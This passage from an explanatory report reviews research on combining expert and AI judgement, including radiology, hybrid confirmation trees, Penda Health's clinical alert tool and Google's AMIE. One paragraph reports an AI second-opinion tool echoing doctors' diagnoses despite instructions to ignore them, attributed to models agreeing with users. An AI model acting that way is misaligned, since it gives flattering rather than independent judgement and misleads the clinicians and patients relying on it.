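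Ming also gave participants cognitive ability tests and personality questionnaires. General cognitive ability correlated with accuracy at about 0.45 among people without AI, but at only 0.10 among people with it. Perspective-taking, the habit of considering other people's points of view, correlated with accuracy at 0.32 among people with AI. Ming concludes that AI makes raw ability less important and collaborative qualities more important.

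The data support this only weakly. If ability mattered equally in both conditions, a gap at least as large as the one between 0.45 and 0.10 would occur by chance about 11% of the time with so few people, and more often after accounting for how they were grouped into teams. Perspective-taking was also related to accuracy without AI, at about 0.45, so it wasn't an advantage specific to working with AI. This differs from what Riedl and Weidmann found, perhaps because Ming's participants without AI still had two human teammates.

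A side experiment tested a model that asked questions and refused to give answers. Nine of the 30 people who used it became Cyborgs, compared with nine of 42 in the main study, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who might otherwise have adopted the AI's answers did about as badly as people without AI, and users disliked the model. Ming is preparing a larger replication that will try to assign people to styles of working, which would help show whether the style itself affects accuracy.

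### How far solo skill carries over

Solo skill still matters in several of these datasets. Riedl and Weidmann found that high-ability people did best overall with AI, even though low-ability people gained the most. In Ming's pilot, the Cyborgs scored clearly higher on both tests of cognitive ability than other people who used AI. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that ability stops mattering, although the small groups make both results uncertain.

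Solo scores can still be useful when weaker people gain a lot from AI. Suppose one adviser gets 90% of cases right alone and another gets 60%, and that with AI they get 93% and 80%. The weaker adviser has gained 20 points and the stronger one only 3, but the stronger one is still ahead. The benefit of choosing the stronger adviser has fallen from 30 points to 13.

Solo scores may predict team performance less well among qualified professionals than among the general public. People who have passed the same exams differ less in ability, so other differences, such as how they question the AI, can have more influence on who does best with it. An employer could check this by giving candidates some cases to do alone and some with the AI they would use at work.

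Chang and colleagues tried to predict how often people would answer each question correctly with AI from how often people and AI answered it correctly separately. The predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the results when people could go straight to the AI, and 0.55 when they first had to answer alone, which accounts for about 40% and 30% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because each question received a limited number of answers, but separate accuracy was clearly not enough to predict the results fully.

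### Is the most accurate AI the best teammate?

Gagan Bansal and colleagues argued in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021) that developers who want good teams shouldn't train an AI for accuracy alone. In the teams they considered, a person either accepts the AI's recommendation or solves the case without it, so the AI's mistakes matter only when the person accepts its advice.

Suppose an expert accepts the AI's answers on the 50 cases where the AI is confident and decides the other 50 alone, getting 40 of those right.

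| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on its 50 confident cases | 46 | 50 |
| Right on its other 50 cases | 42 | 32 |
| Right overall, working alone | 88 | 82 |
| Team's score (confident cases + expert's 40) | 86 | 90 |

Model A is more accurate, but Model B makes the better team because all its mistakes are on cases that the expert decides. The team with Model B also beats Model A alone. This advantage depends on how well the expert handles those cases. If they are hard for people too and the expert gets only 35 of them right, the team with Model B scores 85 and loses its advantage. The example also works only if the model's confidence is a reliable sign of when it is right.

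Bansal and colleagues supported the argument by training models on real datasets, with assumed values for human skill and the penalty for mistakes. This doesn't show whether people behave like the expert in their calculation.

*ChatBench* partly tests this by comparing a stronger and a weaker model, both alone and with people. On 396 questions, GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B when the models worked alone. With people, its lead was 9 points if they could use the AI immediately and 5 points if they had to answer alone first. The more accurate model still made the better team, but by a much smaller margin.

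Chang and colleagues give two reasons. People often phrased their requests less clearly than the original question, which made GPT-4o less accurate. They also sometimes noticed mistakes in the AI's reasoning, and Llama made more mistakes for them to notice. On the mathematics questions, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone, while people with Llama did no worse than Llama alone.

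How researchers test the AI alone also affects the comparison. When Chang and colleagues let the models answer only with a letter, as many standard tests do, the models' accuracy differed from that of people with AI by 21 points on average. Letting the models write a full answer halved the difference. Part of the apparent gap between models and teams can therefore come from testing models in a way that people don't use them.

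Ming's pilot is less informative here than its title suggests. According to the title, model benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) don't predict how well people do with AI. But Ming doesn't compare the accuracy of people who used the four models. Ming instead treats human cognitive ability as the equivalent of a benchmark score, which can't show whether a better model would have helped.

The more accurate model is still a sensible first choice when an organisation knows nothing else about the models it is considering. But a 10-point lead on a benchmark doesn't necessarily improve advice by 10 points, and a cheaper model might do nearly as well in practice. Testing two or three models with the organisation's own staff would show more directly which one leads to the best advice.

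### Adding a colleague or an AI

Organisations can also improve a team by adding members. The Procter & Gamble experiment described earlier compared individuals and pairs, with and without GPT-4. Dell’Acqua and colleagues have since published final results for 791 professionals. Each pair combined one person from research and development with one from the commercial side. Experts graded the proposals without knowing which condition each came from. The table gives the results in standard deviations above the average for one person without AI.

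| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Gain from the second person | 0.24 | 0.02 | |

A second person helped when there was no AI, but added almost nothing when there was. Pairs' gain from AI was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The benefits of a colleague and of AI apparently overlapped.

One reason may be that both broadened the range of people's ideas. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff market-oriented ones, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. But it isn't clear that AI made experience irrelevant. People who regularly developed products gained 0.43 from using AI alone, compared with 0.32 for those who didn't, a difference within the margin of error.

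Pairs without AI were still better at choosing between ideas. Each person or pair came up with five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people and pairs with AI. But the people and pairs with AI chose better ideas on average, because AI had improved all five. Individuals with AI wrote proposals more than twice as long as those by individuals without it, which may have influenced the graders.

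The information an AI has about a case can matter as much as its capability. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) studied 81 teams on a *hidden profile* task, in which nobody can identify the best option from their own information. For example, three advisers may all know the same two advantages of pension plan A, while each also knows a different advantage of plan B. Plan A looks better to each adviser, but together they know three advantages of plan B and only two of plan A. Groups often get such problems wrong because they mostly discuss what everybody already knows.

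Zercher and colleagues compared teams with no AI, teams with a ChatGPT-based AI that held the relevant information in one place, and teams with an AI whose knowledge was incomplete in the same way as a human member's. Only the teams with the well-informed AI made more accurate decisions than the human teams. Questionnaires, videos and chat records showed that members mistrusted the partly informed AI more and spent more effort criticising it.

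This was an exploratory experiment, and an AI with all the information might have solved the problem without the team. Still, the result gives advisory firms a reason to consider what information their AI can access before paying for a better model. A lawyer and an accountant who advise the same client may each have half the relevant documents. An AI that can read both sets can point out a conflict between them that a more capable AI would miss if it saw only the lawyer's files.

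Adding AI can also make a team worse. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which team performance fell even though the AI was better than humans at its part of the task, because people trusted one another less and coordinated badly. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* reports an experiment in which 288 researchers tried to reproduce published social science results. Those who used ChatGPT as an assistant did better than those who left most of the work to it, but no better than those who worked without AI.

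## Does it matter who judges first and who settles disagreements?

The same experts and AI can give more or less accurate advice depending on how an organisation arranges them. Trials that changed whether the expert or the AI judged first have so far found no clear difference in overall accuracy. Changing who settles their disagreements has made a clearer difference, although the best-studied alternative also takes more of the experts' time.

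### Why experts gain little from an AI adviser

In the usual arrangement, AI-as-advisor, experts settle every disagreement with the AI themselves, so they have to judge disputes about their own answers. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how well this works with 227 professional radiologists. Each radiologist read chest X-rays of past patients under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both.

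The AI, an image classifier, used only the X-ray to estimate the probability of each abnormality. By itself, it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Many of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so "accurate" here means close to the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who had both the X-ray and the patient's history.

Seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' average accuracy, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to those predictions. They also took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history did bring their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion, so the radiologists could use information that the AI didn't have. A statistical combination of the radiologists' estimates and the AI's predictions would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

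Average accuracy stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. They reduced accuracy when the AI was unsure, and when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong. Extra information can't make people less accurate on average if they combine it correctly with what they already know, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly.

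Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes by fitting a model to the radiologists' estimates. The model uses odds, the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. In simplified form,

log odds with the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds without the AI.

For someone who combines the information correctly, b and d are both 1, and "evidence from the AI" includes only what the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists' b was smaller than their d, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, even though both relied on the same X-ray. Amin and colleagues had modelled this double counting mathematically.

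Suppose there is a 50% chance of an abnormality before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist and the AI then each put the probability at 75%.

| How the radiologist combines the two readings | AI noticed something different | AI relied on the same shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 90% | 75% |
| As if independent, with full weight on the AI | 90% | 90% |
| As if independent, with half weight on the AI | 84% | 84% |

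A radiologist who makes both mistakes (the last row) is too cautious when the AI has found something new and too confident when it hasn't. Giving the AI too little weight does no harm by itself, because the radiologist still moves toward the right answer, just not far enough. Double counting, however, can push the radiologist past it.

Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone. If radiologists learned to combine the information correctly, many more cases would be best sent to a radiologist with the AI. Moehring has also suggested changing the AI. According to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, a slightly less accurate AI could make a better team if it were trained on information the expert hasn't seen, because the expert would have less information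 to count twice.

The program gave the radiologists only probabilities, and they couldn't question it. A language model that explains its reasoning and responds to objections might be easier to use well, and doctors have tried consulting one both before and after making their own judgments.

### Should the expert or the AI go first?

People who see someone else's answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. This is a reason to have experts judge before they see the AI's answer. But an expert who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, which favors letting the AI go first.

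Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), the journal version of the trial they first released in June 2025. Seventy doctors worked on Goh's diagnostic cases with a customised GPT-4. Of these, 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered with their usual reference works, gave their answers to the AI and then revised them. In both groups, the AI could also summarise where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed.

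Doctors scored 85% when the AI judged first and 82% when the doctors judged first. The second group had scored 75% before consulting the AI. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 points.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on one part of the score, which covered the final diagnosis and the next steps. This part matters most to a patient, but the result comes from one of several comparisons in a trial that Everett and colleagues call exploratory. When the doctors went first, consulting the AI raised their score on this part in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

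Having the doctor go first also unexpectedly biased the AI's analysis toward the doctor's answers, even though the AI had been instructed to disregard them. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. The AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first, but in only 3% when the AI had. Language models often agree with their users, possibly because their training rewards answers that people like.

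If an AI sees a doctor's answer before giving a second opinion, it may just repeat that answer, and the doctor could mistake this for independent confirmation. An organisation can avoid this by giving the AI the case without the expert's answer and comparing the two answers afterwards. It then still has to decide what to do when the expert and the AI disagree.

### How a hybrid confirmation tree works

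A *hybrid confirmation tree* hands the disagreement to somebody else. It has three steps:

1. An expert and an AI judge the case without seeing each other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second expert judges the case, and that answer is final.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) calculated how accurate this arrangement is for questions with two possible answers in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. Let *h* be each expert's accuracy and *a* the AI's, and assume all errors are independent. The final answer can be right in three ways. The table applies the formulas to the earlier example of an 80% accurate expert and an 85% accurate AI.

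| How the final answer comes out right | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The first expert and the AI are both right | h × a | 68.0% |
| Only the first expert is right, and the tie-breaker agrees with the expert | h × (1 − a) × h | 9.6% |
| Only the AI is right, and the tie-breaker agrees with the AI | (1 − h) × a × h | 13.6% |
| Total | | 91.2% |

The tree is therefore more accurate than the expert or the AI alone. It uses the second expert only when the first expert and the AI disagree, which happens in 29% of cases, so it uses an average of 1.29 experts per case. A vote among three experts, with the third called in only when the first two disagreed, would be right in 89.6% of cases and use an average of 2.32 experts.

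The tree overrules the AI only when two experts independently reject its answer. If each expert is 80% accurate, both will be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 64/68, or about 94%, of the time. The tree therefore improves on the AI only if the AI is less than about 94% accurate. With a 96% accurate AI, the tree would be right in only 94.7% of cases, because the experts would overrule more correct answers than wrong ones.

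Assuming that the experts and the AI make errors independently is optimistic. In the earlier example with 50 sharp scans and 50 blurred ones, both make most of their mistakes on the blurred scans. The tie-breaker then sees mainly blurred scans, on which experts are only 64% accurate. The tree's accuracy falls from 91.2% to about 87%, 2 points above the AI's.

Results on real data are even less favourable. Berger and colleagues simulated the tree on six sets of recorded human and AI judgements about skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical events and whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six sets. In five of them, people's judgements resembled one another's more than they resembled the AI's. Two people who reject the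 AI's answer may therefore be making the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

The tree can still be the better choice when the law or professional rules require a human decision, because at least one person has independently reached every final answer. It also lets an organisation choose which errors to risk. Most diagnostic AI systems produce a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as a "yes". If a cancer clinic sets this threshold very low, the AI's result is almost always "tumour", and two doctors have to find no tumour before a patient gets the all-clear. The clinic will miss fewer tumours but raise more false alarms. A very high threshold has the opposite effect, because two doctors then have to find a tumour before the patient is treated as having one.

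### The tree compared with AI-as-advisor

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with AI-as-advisor on ten datasets containing 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. For the tree, it took judgements that people had made without AI and combined them with the AI's answers in every possible pairing of a first judge and a tie-breaker. For AI-as-advisor, it used the final decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice.

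The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The intervals in the table show that some of the results for individual datasets could be due to chance.

| Task | Tree's lead over AI-as-advisor, in points (95% interval) | Cases that needed a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 6.6 (3.0 to 10.3) | 49% |
| Predicting rearrest | 5.8 (4.6 to 7.1) | 38% |
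| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
| Detecting deepfake videos | 4.6 (1.1 to 7.8) | 42% |
| Skin cancer, 109 dermatologists | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
| Judging news headlines | 3.0 (−4.2 to 9.9) | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experienced doctors | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
| Book reviews, positive or negative | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, less experienced doctors | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |
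| Beer reviews, positive or negative | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.3) | 30% |

The 4.45-point lead is probably too high an estimate for professional advice. More than half of the cases come from the rearrest study, whose participants were members of the public. Giving each dataset equal weight lowers the average lead to about 3.4 points, and the four medical datasets average about 2.8.

The tree's advantage comes from how it handles disagreements. The next table shows how often each arrangement reached the right answer when a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

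| | AI right, person wrong | AI wrong, person right |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Final answer right with AI-as-advisor | 34% | 80% |
| Final answer right with the tree | 71% | 47% |

When the AI's advice was correct but contradicted people's own answer, they adopted it only 34% of the time. Tie-breakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. But tie-breakers rejected the AI's mistakes only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. One reason is that cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so a fresh judge tends to make the same mistake.

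In 100 typical cases, AI-as-advisor would get about 17.5 of the disagreements right (21 × 0.34 + 13 × 0.80), and the tree would get about 21 right (21 × 0.71 + 13 × 0.47). Always following the AI would also get 21 right, so on these averages the tree recovers the accuracy that people lose by rejecting good advice but does not clearly improve on the AI alone.

The tree is also a poor choice if the AI's mistakes are rare but dangerous, because in these data AI-as-advisor caught more of the AI's mistakes than the tree did in cases where the first person had been right.

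### Can better advice-taking close the gap?

Experts would not need a tie-breaker if they handled the AI's advice well enough. Berger and colleagues distinguish two reasons why they might not. Experts may have poor *discrimination*, meaning they can't tell correct advice from incorrect, or a *response bias*, meaning they tend to accept or reject advice regardless of its quality.

People in the ten datasets accepted 34% of the correct advice that contradicted them and 20% of the incorrect advice, so they could tell the two apart somewhat but were reluctant to accept either. At these rates, a team of an 80% accurate expert and an 85% accurate AI would be right in 68.0 + 9.6 + 5.8 = 83.4% of cases, slightly less than the AI alone. To match the tree's 91.2%, the expert would have to accept 80% of the correct advice while still rejecting 80% of the incorrect advice.

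The best way to improve AI-as-advisor depends on the task. For the fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people were 51% accurate, hardly better than guessing. Following more of the AI's advice would have made AI-as-advisor at least as good as the tree. For the book reviews, people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%, so to match the tree, people would have had to become much better at recognising when the AI was right. Berger and colleagues' model, which uses accuracy, discrimination and response bias, correctly predicted which arrangement would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. The model used rates of accepting advice measured in the same datasets, so this result tests the explanation but doesn't show how well the model would predict the performance of new teams.

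A common way to try to improve discrimination is to give people explanations. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with AI-as-advisor in 16 conditions where people received explanations or extra information. The tree did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three. In three of those 11, however, people saw highlighted words or similar examples but not the AI's answer, so the tree's record is less impressive than it looks.

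All three losses came from the hotel reviews. A tie-breaker who is right 51% of the time is little better than a coin toss, so much of the AI's accuracy was lost in the tree. The tree still beat plain advice on this task, because people followed that advice too rarely. Its largest loss, 6 points, was to people who got the advice and were also told how accurate the AI was. Telling people the AI's accuracy costs much less than hiring a second judge, and may be enough when the AI is far more accurate than they are.

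### Who should break the tie?

Five of the datasets recorded the same people's judgements with and without AI, so Berger and colleagues could sort these people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. The table shows how many percentage points better or worse the tree did than giving the first judge the AI's advice.

| First judge | Any tie-breaker | Weak tie-breaker | Average tie-breaker | Strong tie-breaker |
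|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | +8.0 | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Average | +3.2 | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Strong | +1.9 | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

People at every skill level did better on average in the tree, and weak judges gained the most. But the tree did slightly worse than AI-as-advisor whenever the tie-breaker was weak. A clinic with one senior doctor and several trainees should therefore have the trainees judge first and the senior doctor settle disputes. The senior doctor would then see perhaps a third of the cases, the ones where experience is most likely to help.

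The reported gains from a strong tie-breaker are probably overestimates. Berger and colleagues used the same answers to rank people and to build the trees, so someone who got lucky on a few cases was ranked as strong, and those lucky answers also went into the tree. In one of the skin cancer studies, each dermatologist judged only about 15 lesions. Contrary to the general pattern, the strongest dermatologists in that study gained 8.4 points from the tree and the weakest gained nothing.

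Nobody in any of these datasets worked as a tie-breaker. The researchers assembled the teams afterwards from separate judgements. A real tie-breaker would know that an expert and an AI had disagreed and might examine the case more carefully. They might also guess which answer came from the AI, or hesitate to contradict a colleague, and then their judgement would no longer be independent, as the tree requires.

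The comparison also favours the tree because it used between 1.2 and 1.5 people per case, while AI-as-advisor needs only one. Some of the tree's lead may come from the extra judgement rather than the arrangement. A fairer test would give AI-as-advisor teams a second expert for some cases too. Whether the extra expert time is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do.

### Pooling judgements by formula

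The tree treats a hesitant answer the same as a certain one. It also suits yes-or-no questions better than open-ended ones, where the first expert, the AI and the tie-breaker might give three different answers. Statistical pooling can avoid both problems by weighting each judgement and choosing the answer with the most support.

Zöller and colleagues, discussed earlier, tested pooling on open-ended diagnoses. They used more than 40,000 diagnoses to simulate groups of doctors, groups made up of five leading AI models, and mixed groups. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the doctors on average, and mixed groups did better still. Adding one AI to a group of doctors substantially improved its accuracy, and so did adding a doctor to a group of AIs, because doctors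 often knew the answer when the AI models failed.

These groups were again simulated, and the cases were short written ones. The doctors never saw the AI's diagnoses, so they couldn't reject good advice or accept bad advice. The results therefore show how much useful information the doctors and the models have between them, which is more than most teams use. They don't show whether the pooled diagnoses would lead to better treatment.

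Yáñez and colleagues tested a simpler form of pooling in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. Their method multiplies each member's confidence by a weight learned from past cases, then adds up the results for each answer. Suppose an expert chooses A with a confidence of 0.9, while an AI chooses B with 0.5. If the expert's weight is 1 and the AI's is 1.5, A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.75, so the team chooses A. If the method ignored confidence, the team would choose B because the AI has the larger weight.

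In one test, Yáñez and colleagues asked 171 neuroscientists and three versions of Llama 2, an older language model from Meta, to tell a study's real summary from one with altered results. The test covered 100 neuroscience studies, and each neuroscientist judged three of them. The models were more accurate than the neuroscientists, but adding a human judgement improved every team of one, two or three models. When the researchers left confidence out of the calculation of a team's answer, adding a human no longer helped reliably.

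In their other test, people and image classifiers tried to identify objects in distorted pictures, and adding a person helped whether or not confidence was taken into account. Confidence is useful only if people and models are right more often when they are more certain. As described earlier, Shi, Christ and colleagues tried to choose between humans and an AI by comparing their confidence on safety questions, but their attempts did not beat the better member on average.

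Yáñez and colleagues avoided the strongest language models because a model that is rarely wrong leaves little for a human to add. Their results therefore don't show that a neuroscientist would improve a 2026 model's answers. To find out, an organisation can test the formula on its own past cases if it knows the correct answers. It needs such cases anyway to learn the formula's weights, but it can start using the tree without any.

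Pooling also changes the expert's role, because the formula may produce an answer that the expert rejected but that somebody still has to explain to the client. In AI-as-advisor and in the tree, a person can defend the final answer as their own judgement.

### Groups that talk to each other

The tree and a formula can both be used without discussion, but professionals often discuss difficult cases, and their organisation then has to decide when to bring in the AI. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues compared three arrangements with 46 master's students who solved 19 logic puzzles. A simulated AI gave the right answer to 13 of the puzzles. Each student first wrote down an answer privately. Some students then worked alone with the AI, and the others worked in teams of four that saw the AI's answer either before or after their discussion.

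| Arrangement | Final answers right |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 68.4% |
| One student with the AI | 69.1% |
| Team that discussed first, then saw the AI's answer | 75.0% |
| Team that saw the AI's answer, then discussed | 78.9% |

The teams scored higher than the single students and the AI, but neither kind of team was significantly more accurate than the AI. There were only a few teams, and the AI-first teams started ahead. Before any discussion or advice, their members' combined private answers were right on 57.9% of puzzles, compared with 50.0% for the other teams. The AI-first teams' final lead of about 4 points was smaller than this initial difference, so the experiment gives no good reason to prefer either order.

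Judging by Natali and colleagues' error counts, the AI's answers seem to have improved performance more than discussion with peers, which the researchers regard as the strongest boost. In the teams that discussed first, discussion raised accuracy by about 8 points, from 50.0% to 57.9%, and seeing the AI's answer then raised it by about 17 points, to 75.0%. Part of the second gain may come from having another minute to think.

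Natali and colleagues suspect that a team becomes less willing to listen to the AI once it has reached a consensus. Individual experts can be similarly stubborn when they receive advice after committing to an answer. But the teams that discussed first had only one minute to consider the AI's answer, while the AI-first teams had two minutes to discuss the puzzle with that answer available. A longer final discussion might have removed the difference.

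## Should the AI check the expert, or the expert the AI?

Having either the AI or the expert check the other's work can help, but neither arrangement has proved reliable. In clinics where an AI checked clinicians' work, patient records contained fewer errors, but patients didn't clearly do better. Doctors who checked an AI's work caught details it had invented, but they made its diagnoses worse more often than better. None of these studies tested both arrangements on the same cases, so the two can only be compared indirectly.

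A checker reviews finished work, as the AI did when it flagged the invalid course in the student's schedule. In the hybrid confirmation tree, by contrast, people and AI judge a case without seeing each other's answers. The result of checking depends on which errors the checker can detect and on what happens after the checker points one out.

### An AI that checks clinicians

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most patients. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review each patient's record while the officer fills it in, but the officer still makes every decision. When the officer moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis, the tool shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer may open, or a red warning that the officer must acknowledge.

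*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 106 officers. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the officers in each clinic. Doctors who didn't know which officers had it then rated a sample of the records. The table shows the results after a one-month introductory period.

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool (95% interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
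|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% (22 to 41) | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% (1 to 19) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7 to 24) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7 to 18) | 14 |

Staff from Penda and OpenAI ran this study, and OpenAI paid for it. The ratings are also noisy, since two doctors who rated the same record agreed only modestly more often than they would by chance. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, which may have impressed the raters, and their visits took about 16 minutes, compared with 13 for officers without it.

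A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other.

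The trial therefore suggests that a large benefit is unlikely but does not rule out a small one. An expert panel again preferred the records of officers who had the tool, and these officers had 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis. Better decisions may have had little effect on the main result because so few treatments failed in either group. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on rare outcomes such as death or hospital admission would require more than 100,000 patients.

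An average can also hide a case where catching a problem matters a great deal to one person. Michigan Public (2026) reported on an officer who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's heart and credited the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect. She believed that on any other day she would have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

### Why good alerts aren't enough

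An alert prevents an error only if the AI notices the error and the clinician then corrects it. A more sensitive AI notices more errors, but clinicians may correct a smaller share of them because they start to ignore alerts after seeing many false alarms. Suppose clinicians make errors in 30 of 100 visits and a clinic can choose between two thresholds for showing an alert.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
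|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 12 | 24 |
| False alarms | 3 | 36 |
| Correct alerts that clinicians act on | 70% | 30% |
| Errors corrected | 8.4 | 7.2 |

With the low threshold, the AI finds twice as many errors, but clinicians correct fewer of them. These numbers are invented, but Penda had the same problem during testing. Too many red warnings appeared because officers hadn't recorded every detail of a patient's history, so Penda relaxed that requirement. Warnings could also come too late. When they appeared only once a patient was on the way to the laboratory or pharmacy, the officer had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to change.

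Even after these adjustments, many officers ignored the warnings. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, including visits by officers without the tool, whose records the AI reviewed silently. At first, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the warnings had made little difference. Penda then sped up the software, coached officers and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Officers with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than the others in the introductory month, a difference that could be chance, and 13% fewer afterwards.

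The 2026 trial added no incentives to follow the AI's advice, which may help explain its weaker result. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The experts considered 92% safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases, and at least 634 of those involved good alerts, so under-reliance was a much bigger problem than over-reliance.

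This balance can shift when the AI's advice is less selective. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu and colleagues reviewed 1,469 records from an earlier version of the tool, which gave general feedback on request. The AI made a harmful recommendation in 115 cases, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final record. In 118 cases, officers eliminated a risk in their own notes by following the AI's advice. An AI checker can evidently introduce errors as well as remove them, even when a clinician makes the final decision.

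The absence of an alert can mislead too. In Korom and colleagues' study, the doctors found a significant error in 21% of diagnoses that ended with a green tick, compared with 46% of those that ended with a red warning. The colours were informative, but a tick did not guarantee an acceptable diagnosis, and the doctors found no significant error in more than half of the diagnoses that ended with a red warning.

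### Doctors who check an AI

Google's medical chatbot AMIE reverses the roles, with a doctor checking the AI's work. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), actors played patients in 60 scenarios and described their symptoms to AMIE in a text chat. A second AI agent screened AMIE's replies to keep out personal medical advice. AMIE then drafted a message to the patient and a medical note with a diagnosis and a plan. An experienced primary-care doctor could read the chat, edit the drafts, and either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

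The same doctors also reviewed drafts by less experienced doctors and by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, without knowing who or what had written them. AMIE's drafts were better than both human groups' drafts. An automatic grader marked AMIE's leading diagnosis correct in 82% of scenarios, compared with 53% for the less experienced doctors and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

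Reviewers approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93% of scenarios. They consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented, and often added tests or arranged more urgent care. But independent doctors who compared the drafts before and after editing found that the edits had improved AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Reviewers improved the less experienced doctors' diagnoses in 12 scenarios. The independent doctors also thought reviewers had failed to edit AMIE's message appropriately in 43% of scenarios.

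Editing a draft, like overriding an AI's advice, helps only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. This is harder when the drafts are better, which may be why reviewers improved the less experienced doctors' drafts more than AMIE's. If 80% of drafts are right, the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong draft as to spoil a right one, and if 95% are right, more than 19 times as likely. As an AI improves, a reviewer who used to make its drafts more accurate may therefore start to make them less accurate.

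Reviewing a case took about 40% less time than a full consultation by text with a doctor. The comparison is with an earlier study, so the figure is only a rough guide to the time a clinic would save. Reviewers also found the work demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long. The setting may have made the reviewers look worse than they are. They had no special training for the task and couldn't question the patient themselves, and they may have edited for purposes, such as billing, that the independent doctors didn't have in mind. Google's parent company employed all the researchers.

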